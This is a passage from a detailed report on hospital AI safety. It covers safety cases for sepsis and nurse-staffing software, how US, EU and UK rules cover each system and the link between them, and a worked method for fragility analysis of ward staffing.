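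*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to it. Experts agree on few rules for treating sepsis, so the researchers looked for doses that were plainly too high or too low. They defined four unsafe decisions and counted how often the clinicians in the records had made them.

| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | Share in which clinicians made it |
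|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite very low blood pressure and signs of low blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose, despite adequate blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

The original AI Clinician already made fewer of these decisions than the clinicians did. The difference was statistically significant for every hazard except withholding fluid from patients with signs of low blood volume, which was the rarest situation.

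The researchers then changed the system's reward and retrained it. The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care. They subtracted 30 points for each unsafe decision, an amount they found by trial and error.

| Who chose the doses | Unsafe decisions, out of 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| AI Clinician with penalties | 18,929 |

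The retrained system made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, but only about 6% fewer than the original version. It still made nearly 19,000, because a penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it. A fixed rule could have blocked them all, but it would also have blocked doses that some patients need. For example, doctors may want a patient with a brain injury to have high blood pressure.

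This exception also makes the comparison with clinicians hard to interpret. When clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated, the patients tended to be less ill in other ways, so some of the decisions labelled unsafe may have been sensible. A 12% drop in these decisions therefore doesn't mean 12% less harm.

The study doesn't complete several stages of the safety argument. The published counts come from the training data, so they show that the penalties changed the system's behaviour but not that the change would hold for new patients. Festor and colleagues estimated from the old records how much reward the system would have earned had doctors followed its advice, but they didn't test whether patients would do better. The estimate fell from 99.5 to 90 after the penalties were added, compared with about 0 for the clinicians. The researchers expected some fall, because penalties lower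 the reward by definition. They also left out the data and deployment stages of AMLAS, and acknowledge that a finished product would have to address many more hazards, such as giving fluid to a patient with heart failure.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) later tested the other half of the argument, that a doctor would stop a dangerous dose. The study put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients, and the AI gave unsafe advice for two of them. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe advice, but also 29% of the safe advice. The study's headline figure of 92% includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion, and assumes the senior doctor would have refused the advice.

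Even 83% is probably too high for a real ward, because the researchers wrote the advice themselves, made the unsafe doses extreme and put the doctors under no time pressure. Eye-tracking glasses worked for half of the doctors, and showed that those doctors looked longer at unsafe advice but didn't go back to the monitor or the chart to find out why it looked wrong. Without checking the chart, a doctor could miss a subtler error.

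Good average results can also hide poor advice for some patients. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, checked a sepsis AI against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but it performed significantly worse in complex cases. In an experiment with six complex treatment decisions, physicians who saw its plain recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the AI, they would have chosen the best treatment 31.8% of the time. A safety case for such a system should therefore report results for complex patients separately and would have to count the doctor's judgement as one of the controls.

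### Safety cases for staffing software

We found no published safety case for nurse-staffing software, although vendors and hospitals may have unpublished ones. The closest document is PRSB's *Nursing Care Needs Standard Clinical Safety Case Report* (2023), from a British body that sets standards for care records. It covers a standard for information about nursing needs, not software that allocates nurses. It does include an example of safety review, in which the team revised the first draft after the clinical safety officer commented on the hazard log.

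The lack of a public example may stem partly from people seeing staffing software as administrative. But the DCB standards, as quoted in James Paget University Hospitals' *Freedom of Information Request*, define a health IT system as a product that provides electronic information "for health or social care purposes". An acuity score seems to fit that definition, whatever the law turns out to require.

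A hospital could borrow from the AI Clinician study to start its own safety case. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* suggests that penalties would work for any reinforcement-learning system, provided researchers can define undesirable behaviour. Some of that behaviour is easy to define for nurse assignment. NurseSchedRL, the home-care program described earlier, can send a nurse with none of the skills a patient needs, and its developer could penalise or block such assignments. Overload is harder to define, because the program would measure a nurse's workload with the same acuity scores that might be wrong. The safety case would need an independent measure of workload, such as the charge nurse's estimate, and evidence of what happens when every ward's score is too low at once.

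### Keeping the evidence honest

A safety case can go out of date the day after someone signs it. Pan and colleagues say a developer should record every change to the model, a prompt, a tool or the workflow and retest whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply. A hospital can do the same only if the vendor announces its updates, so the contract should require notice.

The evidence also has to include the bad results. In a lawsuit reported in 2026, Traci Tamiko Eto, a former leader at the Mayo Clinic, alleges that the team behind an AI assistant called MAYA deleted unflattering test results, overstated what it could do and pushed it forward without proper oversight. The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help* describes these allegations, relaying a report by Minnesota Public Radio. According to the suit, MAYA's error rate was at one point as high as 67%. Eto joined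 the American hospital group in 2023 to help build safeguards around its AI, and she says that it demoted and then fired her for raising the alarm.

Mayo says it is committed to responsible AI and builds privacy, security and compliance into its work. No court has tested the claims. The 67% is also hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted as an error and how early in development they measured it, since a prototype may fail most of its tests and still become a safe product.

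Whether or not the allegations are true, someone reviewing a safety case can guard against selective evidence by asking for a dated list of every test the team ran, including the ones it abandoned, and comparing it with the computer logs. The reviewer can also check whether the safety officer reports to the manager whose project is under review. If so, the officer needs a way to take concerns to someone else.

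## Which laws and standards cover each system

A hospital can choose to write a safety case for its staffing software, but whether anyone can require one depends on the country. The table lists what someone must show, to whom and when, for each system and for the effects the two systems have on each other.

| | Diagnostic system | Nurse-assignment system | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Makers of alerts and image readers usually apply to the federal regulator before sale. Makers of some advisory tools don't have to. | The maker shows the regulator nothing. The hospital must satisfy inspectors that it has enough nurses and that a registered nurse assigns them. | Nobody has to show anything, unless one product contains both and the regulator asks. |
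| European Union | The maker shows an independent body, before sale, that the product meets device law. AI Act duties follow on 2 August 2028. | Usually nothing. If the tool allocates work by nurses' traits or behaviour, the maker must meet the AI Act from 2 December 2027. | Makers of devices and of high-risk AI must consider other systems, each for its own product. |
| United Kingdom | The maker shows before sale that the product meets device law, sometimes by its own declaration. England also requires safety cases. | Device law rarely applies. England requires safety cases if the tool counts as health IT. | The hospital's safety case in England could cover it, but no rule demands a joint test. |

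Several of these rules are changing, so an analyst should check the current text before relying on them.

### Diagnostic AI in the United States

American law treats software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The maker of a riskier device must apply to the FDA before selling it, usually by showing that it is about as safe and effective as one already on the market.

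In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took five kinds of software out of device law, including limited decision support for clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions that decision support must meet to be exempt:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It works with medical information, such as a lab result or a clinical guideline.
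- It gives a clinician recommendations and doesn't direct the decision.
- It lets the clinician check the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she needn't rely mainly on the software.

An image reader fails the first condition, so it is a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing held that March, also lists sepsis alerts as devices, because they give a specific diagnosis and the decision is urgent. It also lists software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. FDA treats hourly readings as a pattern, but generally not routine vital signs taken at separate visits. Observations every four hours fall in between, but an alert based on them that tells a nurse to act at once would probably still be a device because of the urgency.

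Language-model systems can fall inside or outside FDA's device regulation. Under the 2026 guidance, FDA won't enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a tool may suggest possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and lab results, and name just one when the alternatives are highly improbable. Officials said at the briefing that software using a language model can qualify if it lets the clinician check the basis for its advice. A hospital could therefore be using a diagnostic tool that FDA has never reviewed.

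Showing doctors the basis for a model's answer may not protect patients much. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who thought a source supported the model's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct answer. The FDA may ask a maker for usability testing but has no specific recommendations on what that testing should demonstrate.

FDA keeps urgent decision support under device law because, it says, people rely too much on software when they don't have time to consider other information, a problem known as automation bias. But it judges urgency by what the software is for, not by how busy the ward is. A tool that helps a doctor think through a stable patient's symptoms may be exempt because the doctor is expected to have time to check it. That time may not exist when two nurses are absent and the doctor is covering three wards. The exemption therefore depends partly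 on an assumption about staffing that nobody is required to test.

FDA could also start regulating these tools, since it has only chosen not to enforce the rules. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, asks FDA to make this non-enforcement policy permanent. The association also asks for risk-based standards for how vendors measure AI devices after hospitals start using them, because existing device rules don't fully account for problems such as drift.

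### Updates and generative AI

A device maker normally needs a new application to make a significant change to its model. With a predetermined change control plan, the maker can release the updates the plan covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry, and FDA reviews the plan along with the product.

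The protection this gives depends on the tests in the plan. If a plan lets the maker retrain a sepsis alert as long as it still flags 80% of cases, an update could pass even if it greatly increased false alerts, as in the earlier sepsis example. A hospital should ask to see the plan's limits on false alerts and work out how many nursing hours the worst permitted update would take.

FDA hasn't settled how to test generative AI, such as language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which sets no rules, and invited comments until 19 October. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing on a representative sample. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* (2026) describes an alternative FDA is considering, a "competency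 assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. The requirements would rise with the clinical importance of the task and with how much the system does by itself. Makers might also have to monitor the underlying model, which often belongs to another company.

### Staffing software in the United States

The Cures Act also removed software for the "administrative support of a health care facility" from device law. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) reproduces the statute's examples, which include appointment schedules, business analytics, admissions and practice management. Nurse staffing isn't among them, but the statute introduces them with the word "including", which suggests that the list is open, and rosters and staffing levels fit easily in the same category as appointment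 schedules. FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for software makers, says that administrative support software is likely not a device.

An acuity score is harder to classify because it draws on one patient's orders, drains and medications, and a low score can change the care that patient gets. But its stated purpose is to measure nursing work, not to diagnose or treat, so it is probably outside device law even without the exemption. Added features could change that. The 2019 guidance makes the same distinction for laboratory software, where flagging a result as out of range is a device function but managing the lab's workflow is not. By analogy, an acuity tool that began to mark patients as "possibly deteriorating" would be performing a device function. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) warns that updates can bring a product under device law without its maker intending it.

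FDA can also treat administrative software as a device if it formally finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That finding would require evidence of harm, and the system for collecting such evidence is weak. In 2024 FDA reported that the information available on exempt software showed more benefit than risk. Hall Render's *FDA Requests Input on Non-Device Software Functions and Patient Safety* (2026) notes FDA's caveat that harms may be under-reported because nobody has to report them. McCarty's *FDA recounts problems with CDS, but no denominator offered* (2024) points out that the FDA report lists three adverse events for decision support but gives no rate. Three events could mean that harm is rare or that hardly anyone reports it. In July 2026 FDA asked for more input, including on administrative software.

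The federal anti-discrimination rule issued in 2024 also treats patient care tools and staffing tools differently. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify patient care decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age. According to the National Law Review, it doesn't cover tools for "employment and staffing-related activities". National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* reports that the health department asked whether it should extend the rule to tools that don't directly affect patient care. Nurse assignment does affect patient care, so it is questionable to class all staffing tools as having no direct effect on it.

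### What American hospitals must do themselves

Even where a software maker has no duties, a hospital must meet federal conditions to treat patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The hospital must have enough nurses, and a registered nurse must assign each patient's care according to the patient's needs and the competence of the available staff. A hospital that let a program make assignments without a nurse deciding would break this rule, but one whose charge nurse accepted every proposal without checking it would probably still meet the rule's wording.

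California goes further by setting minimum ratios, such as one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards. These limit the harm a bad acuity score can do. If a ward with 30 patients needs eight nurses and the software calculates that it needs five, the law still requires six. Title 22 of California's regulations also requires hospitals to use a patient classification system to decide when a ward needs more than the minimum. That system must reflect a registered nurse's assessment. At least once a year, a committee must review whether the system measures patients' needs accurately, and at least half of the committee's members must be nurses who care for patients.

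The committee's annual review is a real check on an acuity score, because its members can tell when the score is wrong. But a faulty update made just after one review could go unexamined for almost a year, and the committee doesn't have to check whether a missed diagnosis made a score too low. Most states have no required nurse-to-patient ratios. State laws on clinical AI mostly concern the clinician and the patient. Texas, for example, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell their patients that they use it.

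In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance that covers both kinds of system. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* applies to uses ranging from diagnosis to scheduling. It recommends that a hospital put someone in charge of its AI tools, ask vendors how they tested the tools, check the tools on local patients and keep monitoring them. It also recommends reporting AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent body.

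Under the guidance, monitoring should depend on how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. By those criteria, hospitals should check nurse-assignment tools frequently. But the guidance also says that periodic checks are enough for administrative tools, and a hospital that classifies its acuity software as administrative will probably check it only periodically. The guidance mentions unforeseen interactions within the healthcare environment as a source of error, but it doesn't recommend testing two tools together.

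All of this is voluntary. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification based on the guidance. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the program doesn't certify individual products. A certificate therefore shows that a hospital has a process for overseeing AI, but it doesn't show that a particular tool, such as a sepsis alert, works.

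### When one product contains both

FDA has one rule that could cover the link between the two systems. When a product has a device function and another function, FDA can assess how the other function affects the device function's safety and effectiveness. FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* describes how.

If a vendor sells a sepsis alert and an acuity score as one product, FDA could ask whether the score might corrupt the data that the alert reads, or slow the alert down. But the rule doesn't address harm in the other direction, when the alert (the device function) misses an illness and the acuity score (the other function) stays low as a result. That error can later affect the alert, but only through an overworked nurse, whom a software review could easily leave out.

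If the two systems come from different vendors, the rule doesn't apply at all. Neither vendor has the other's product in its application.

### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally at least a medium-risk device, so an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it before it can be sold. Software for hospital administration generally isn't a medical device.

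The AI Act adds duties such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy for AI it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs outside assessment, as most diagnostic AI is, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so a triage tool may face the earlier date even though it is also a device. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices, which could alter the duties again.

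Annex III lists some uses of AI in employment, including allocating tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". This could cover some nurse-assignment tools and not others, depending on what information about the nurses they use.

| What the tool uses to allocate work | High-risk employment AI? |
|---|---|
| Patients' acuity scores only | Probably not |
| Nurses' licences and competencies | Unclear, because the Act doesn't define "characteristics" |
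| Each nurse's measured speed or fatigue | Probably |
| Each nurse's record of accepting extra shifts | Probably |

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task. But a system that profiles people doesn't qualify for the exemption, and rating how fast each nurse works would almost certainly count as profiling.

If a tool counts as high-risk, its maker can usually assess it without an outside body. A hospital that uses the tool must assign competent people to oversee it, must monitor how it works, and must tell affected staff and their representatives about it. A public hospital must also assess the tool's effect on people's fundamental rights before first use.

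The Act's employment category exists mainly to protect workers, so it is poorly suited to protecting patients. It would probably not cover the standard model, which ignores nurses' experience. A version that considers experience is safer for patients, but it could be covered because it uses a personal characteristic. A vendor might therefore leave experience out to avoid the paperwork.

EU law comes closer than American law to covering the link between the two systems. The Medical Device Regulation requires makers to reduce the risks of harmful interaction between their software and its IT environment. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors arising from interaction with people or other systems. A notified body could reasonably ask the maker of a sepsis alert what happens when staff chart late. But each maker is responsible only for its own product.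 The maker of an acuity score that is neither a medical device nor a high-risk AI system has no matching duty, and nobody has to test the two systems together.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Great Britain's rules still derive from older EU law and put some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where makers declare for themselves that their software meets the rules. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes, which would require outside assessment. It also runs the AI Airlock, where makers and regulators work through the problems of testing particular AI products. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

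Staffing software rarely counts as a medical device in the UK either, so the rules focus on whether a hospital has enough staff. In England, regulations require providers to deploy enough suitably qualified staff, and the Care Quality Commission inspects the providers. In Wales, the law requires a designated person to calculate the nursing level for certain wards using a workload tool, professional judgement and patient outcomes together. This helps protect against a bad acuity score, because if the tool underestimates the work, both the nurses' judgement and the patient outcomes should eventually reveal the error. Scotland requires health boards to assess staffing risks in real time and lets staff report them to someone who can act.

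England's DCB0129 and DCB0160 are the standards most likely to cover the link between the diagnostic and nurse-assignment systems, since they apply to health IT whether or not it is a medical device. A thorough safety officer could record in the hazard log that a missed illness can lead to a low acuity score. But neither standard explicitly requires a hospital to analyse two products together, although NHS England's review of them could change that.

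### Is there a gap?

Regulators generally treat diagnostic AI as a medical device, but in the United States some language-model tools for diagnosis fall outside device rules. Device law mostly doesn't cover staffing software, though California's annual review, Annex III of the EU AI Act and England's standards do. FDA can examine a combined product, European makers must consider interactions, and English hospitals must look for hazards, but none of these rules requires evidence of how a hospital's diagnostic and staffing systems behave together.

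One argument that the present rules are enough is that the hospital is responsible for the patient whatever software it buys. If a low acuity score leaves a ward dangerously short of nurses, the hospital has failed in its duty to provide enough of them and can't excuse itself by blaming a vendor. It is also the only party that knows how its systems connect. A regulator would struggle to check these connections, because ten diagnostic products and five staffing products make 50 pairs, and each pair would behave differently with each hospital's thresholds and charting habits. Since nobody has yet traced an error from a missed illness through staffing and back, a new approval process might cost a lot to prevent something rare.

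These are good reasons not to make FDA or a notified body approve every pair, but weaker reasons to leave things as they are, because a duty to have enough nurses mostly exposes failures after they happen. An inspector who sees a ward staffed exactly as its acuity score recommended may find nothing wrong. The hospital also can't investigate the link properly if the vendor won't explain how the score works or announce its updates, and no American device rule requires a staffing vendor to do either. The lack of evidence doesn't show that harm is rare, because nobody has to report it.

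Approving each system separately can also miss a weakness in how they work together, even when neither maker has misreported anything. Suppose a sepsis alert flags 80% of cases when observations are on time and 50% when they are late. Its maker truthfully reports the 80% figure, having tested the alert on wards where observations were nearly always on time. The hospital's staffing software, whose vendor makes no claims about sepsis, keeps costs down by leaving one shift in five so stretched that observations run late. If sepsis is equally common on all shifts, the alert catches 74% of cases overall (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%), but only half of those on the stretched shifts.

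On balance, the gap is narrower than claimed. Someone is responsible for the result, but nobody has to produce evidence about how the two systems work together before patients depend on them. A hospital could close much of this gap through its contracts, without a new law. It could require the diagnostic vendor to state how late observations can be before the alert becomes unreliable, and the staffing vendor to explain its scoring rules and give notice of changes. It would then need one person with the authority to compare the two answers and delay the launch if they are incompatible.

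## How to carry out a fragility analysis

Anyone deciding whether to delay a launch needs evidence of how the two systems behave together on a bad night. Other fields have already worked out most of the steps for producing it. Economists, for example, test banks and supply chains for harm that grows faster than the shock that causes it. Jordaan and Kirsten did this for South African lamb in *Measuring the fragility of agribusiness value chains*, because they thought it more useful to know how a chain responds to bad events than to predict how likely those events are.

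For a hospital, the work has eight steps:

1. Draw a boundary around both systems and the people who use them.
2. Fix the amount of harm that counts as a failure.
3. Choose the stressors and how far to push each one.
4. Vary one stressor at a time and draw its fragility curve.
5. Test whether harm accelerates.
6. Vary the stressors together.
7. Put the manual way of working through the same tests.
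8. Decide what to change.

### The boundary and the threshold

The boundary of the analysis should include everyone and everything that can pass on an error or stop it. On a typical ward, that means the early-warning score, the acuity score, the rostering and assignment software, the nurses, the charge nurse, the doctor on call and the pool of temporary staff. The pool is easy to forget because it belongs to no single ward, but an analyst who leaves it out has to assume that temporary help is either always available or never available. If the hospital already has an STPA diagram, it will show most of these elements. The analyst should also write down what she treats as fixed, such as the number of beds, so that readers can question those assumptions.

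The threshold for harm must be based on an outcome that both the nurse-assignment and diagnosis systems can affect. One such outcome is a deteriorating patient whose observations are more than an hour overdue, since both a missed illness and a shortage of nurses make that more likely. The share of sepsis cases flagged is unsuitable because it can stay the same when half the nurses are missing. For staffing alone, the usual outcome is an understaffed shift, commonly defined as one that falls at least 15% short of the nursing hours needed.

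On a small ward, one nurse more or less changes the percentage shortfall a lot. If the patients need eight nurses and seven turn up, the ward is 12.5% short and passes. If six turn up, it is 25% short and fails. The analyst should set the margin before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to pick one that makes the ward look safe.

### Stressors and ranges

The analyst can apply most stressors by altering a copy of the data from past shifts and running the software on it. The ranges in this table are only suggestions for a first test.

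| Stressor | How to apply it | First range |
|---|---|---|
| Staff absence | Remove nurses from the roster at random | 0–40% |
| Patient surge | Add patients copied from busy days | 0–30% more patients |
| Scoring error | Lower the acuity scores | 0–30% |
| Late charting | Hold back entries before the software reads them | 0–6 hours |
| Missed illness | Delete alerts, and the orders that followed them | 0–60% of cases |

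Each range should run from an ordinary day, through the worst day on record, to the point where the ward crosses the threshold. Stopping at the worst day on record is risky because the next bad day may be worse. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) gives the example of Dexia, a bank that fell into financial distress a few days after passing a stress test.

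Another common mistake is to hold a stressor constant when it varies in real life. *Use of Lean Response to Improve Pandemic Influenza Surge* describes a model of a Canadian public health laboratory in which staff absence stayed at 5% throughout a 180-day pandemic, even though absence is especially likely to fluctuate during a pandemic. How much this matters depends on the shape of the curve.

### A roster of ten nurses

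Suppose a ward's patients need eight nurses and the hospital rosters ten. Each nurse is absent with probability p, independently of the others. The ward has too few when three or more are absent, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸.

The three subtracted terms are the chances that zero, one or two nurses are absent. At an absence rate of 10%, they are 34.9%, 38.7% and 19.4%, which leaves a 7.0% chance that three or more are absent. Repeating this for other absence rates gives the fragility curve.

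| Absence rate | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of too few nurses | 1.2% | 7.0% | 18.0% | 32.2% | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| Average nursing hours missing per 12-hour shift | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 14.1 | 24.6 |

This example uses a margin of zero, so any shift with fewer than eight nurses counts as a failure. With the 15% margin, the chance of failure at 10% absence would be 1.3% instead of 7.0%. Two hospitals with identical wards could therefore correctly publish figures that differ fivefold because they used different margins.

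The second row shows how bad the shortages are as well as how often they happen. *Vulnerability Modeling for the Adaptation of Physical Systems to Climate Change Extremes* (2026) distinguishes a fragility curve, which gives only the probability of failure, from a vulnerability curve, which gives the expected amount of damage. A hospital should draw both, because being one nurse short and being four short count as the same failure on a fragility curve.

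Analyzing a real ward requires simulation, because its patients' needs vary too. The method in *Assessment of the lognormality assumption of seismic fragility curves using non-parametric representations* (2014) is easy to adapt to a ward. Engineers simulate a building under many earthquakes, record the strength of the shaking and the damage each time, and estimate the fragility curve from those pairs. With 2,500 simulated shifts at one absence rate, an estimated failure rate of 7% has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

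The analyst should simulate severe cases directly, rather than simulate only a few mild ones and extrapolate from them with a standard formula. According to *Seismic fragility curves for structures using non-parametric representations* (2017), engineers typically assume that the curve has the shape of a lognormal distribution. Here, a lognormal curve through the first two points, at 5% and 10% absence, gives a 55% chance of too few nurses at 40% absence, but the true figure is 83%.

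### Does harm accelerate?

The test for accelerating harm takes three points on the curve, a middle one and two others equally far to each side. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, write it as

H = [f(α + Δ) + f(α − Δ)]/2 − f(α),

where f is the harm, α is the middle level of stress and Δ is the size of the step. If larger values of f mean more harm, as they do here, a positive H means that the system is fragile. Taleb and colleagues set Δ by how far the stressor usually strays from its average.

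For the roster, the middle is 10% absence and the step is 5 points. The average of the results at 5% and 15% absence is (1.2% + 18.0%)/2 = 9.6%, which is more than the 7.0% at 10% absence, so H is about 2.5 points. A ward where absence is always 10% will have too few nurses on 7.0% of shifts, while one that alternates between 5% and 15% will have too few on 9.6%, although its average absence is the same.

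For the same reason, the laboratory model's assumption matters more than it seems. If absence on this ward averages 5% because it is 0% half the time and 10% the other half, the chance of having too few nurses is 3.5%, about three times the 1.2% that a constant 5% would give.

Taleb and Douady apply the same test to a government deficit. The deficit is 200 billion at 9% unemployment, but it averages 312.5 billion if unemployment is 8% half the time and 10% the other half.

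H measures whether harm speeds up as a shock gets worse, not how much harm there is. When Taleb and colleagues applied the test to twelve large American banks, one bank had the second-largest loss of capital in the ordinary stress test but ranked only tenth for fragility when several shocks got worse together. Another ranked tenth for loss of capital and fifth for fragility. The first bank's fragility result means that a slightly worse shock wouldn't hurt it disproportionately more, but it would be odd to call the bank safe when its loss in the ordinary test was already so large.

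The test can also mislead when applied to a probability, which has to flatten out as it nears 100%. On this roster, the probability of a failed shift accelerates only up to an absence rate of about 22%. Around 30%, with a step of 10 points, the outer average is 57.8% and the middle is 61.7%, so H is negative, which wrongly suggests that the ward benefits from variation. The missing hours still accelerate there, with an outer average of 15.2 compared with 14.1 in the middle. The ward is already failing on most shifts, so further absences make the failures worse rather than much more frequent.

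Taleb and Douady prefer a measure that includes the size of the losses, because a probability alone leaves out the consequences. An analyst should therefore also run the test on the missing hours, and rely on that result if the two results conflict.

If the results are simulated, this test needs more runs than the curve does, because H is a small difference between larger numbers. With 2,500 simulated shifts at each of the three absence rates, the margin of error on H is about 1.3 points, half the size of H. With 10,000 shifts at each rate, it falls to about 0.6 points.

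### A missed illness hides the need for a ninth nurse

So far the example has assumed that the acuity score is right. Now suppose the early-warning score misses four infections like the one in the earlier example, and each adds 3 hours of nursing that the staffing software doesn't count. Those 12 hours make up one nurse's shift, so the patients need nine nurses, but the dashboard still shows eight.

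| Absence rate | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of too few nurses if the patients need eight (the dashboard's figure) | 1.2% | 7.0% | 18.0% |
| Chance if they really need nine | 8.6% | 26.4% | 45.6% |

At 10% absence, the true chance of a nurse shortage is 26.4%, but the dashboard shows 7.0%. If the hospital rostered one fewer nurse, nine for patients who need eight, the chance would be 22.5%. The hidden need raises the chance slightly more than losing a nurse from the roster would, and a manager can't see it as they could see a missing nurse.

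The table also shows why the analyst has to vary stressors together. From a baseline of 5% absence and a correct score, raising absence to 15% adds 16.8 percentage points to the chance of failure, and understating need by one nurse adds 7.5. The sum of these is about 24 points, but making both changes at once adds 44. Either system's vendor could miss this by testing only its own product, even if it tested honestly.

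H alone would also have missed the hidden need. With it, the outer average is 27.1% and the middle is 26.4%, so H is only 0.7 points, smaller than before. The ward fails almost four times as often but looks less fragile by this test, because its curve is already near its steepest part. Measured in missing hours, H rises slightly, from 0.5 to 0.6. Part of the difficulty is that researchers define fragility differently. *A Framework for Fragility* (Margalef, Mayoral and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ease of failure, while *State Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a disproportionate response to shocks. The hidden need makes failure much easier without making the response much more disproportionate. A hospital needs to know about both, so the analyst should report the height of the curve alongside H.

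Engineers use a fragility surface to show how a system's probability of failure varies with two stressors at once. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) gives the example of an earthquake's strength and its distance. For the ward, the two stressors would be the absence rate and the number of hidden nursing hours.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Five stressors at five levels each make 3,125 combinations, but only 250 if the analyst tests two stressors at a time (ten pairs with 25 combinations each). She should start with pairs that are likely to occur together, such as absence and late charting, and then try all five at once at a few severe levels. Drills also support testing stressors together. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills* describes how a hospital in Saudi Arabia practised for a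 sudden rush of casualties. An hour after the hospital activated its plan, only five physicians and seven nurses from other departments had joined the busiest emergency areas, and two of the simulated patients got worse. An analyst who tested the emergency department alone could have assumed that more help would come.

### When absences share a cause

The roster example assumed that one nurse's absence tells you nothing about another's. Flu and snow make that false. Suppose absence is 5% on four shifts in five and 30% on the fifth, when something keeps many nurses at home. The average is still 10%, and the correlation between any two nurses' absences is only about 0.11 (the variance of the absence rate, 0.01, divided by 0.1 × 0.9). But the chance of too few nurses becomes

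0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 61.7% = 13.3%,

almost twice the 7.0% for independent absences. The average number of missing hours nearly triples, from 1.0 to 2.9.

| Nurses rostered, when patients need eight | Independent absences | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 13.3% |
| 11 | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 5.5% |

A spare nurse protects the ward much less when absences share a cause. Adding an eleventh nurse removes almost three-quarters of the failures in the first column but only about a third in the second, because whatever causes the other nurses' absences may well cause hers too.

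In the first row, correlation surprisingly makes failures slightly less frequent. With nine nurses, even a small absence rate often leaves the ward short, so having more shifts with low absence helps. But the bad shifts are far worse, and the average number of missing hours rises from 3.4 to 4.9. A manager who tracked only the number of understaffed shifts would think correlation had helped.

A hospital can check its own records for correlated absences without knowing their cause. With ten nurses and 10% absence, the number absent per shift should have a variance of 0.9 (10 × 0.1 × 0.9) if absences are independent. In the example with a shared cause, the variance is 1.8. An analyst who finds a variance near 1.8 should use the second column. She should calculate it from similar shifts, such as those in the same month, because more nurses may be absent in January than in May for reasons the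 roster already allows for.

### Comparing with manual working

A steep fragility curve counts against the software only if people do better under the same stress. A fair comparison tests the software and staff with the same shifts, stressors and threshold, using staff who have practised working by hand. It also has to include ordinary shifts, where software often does well.

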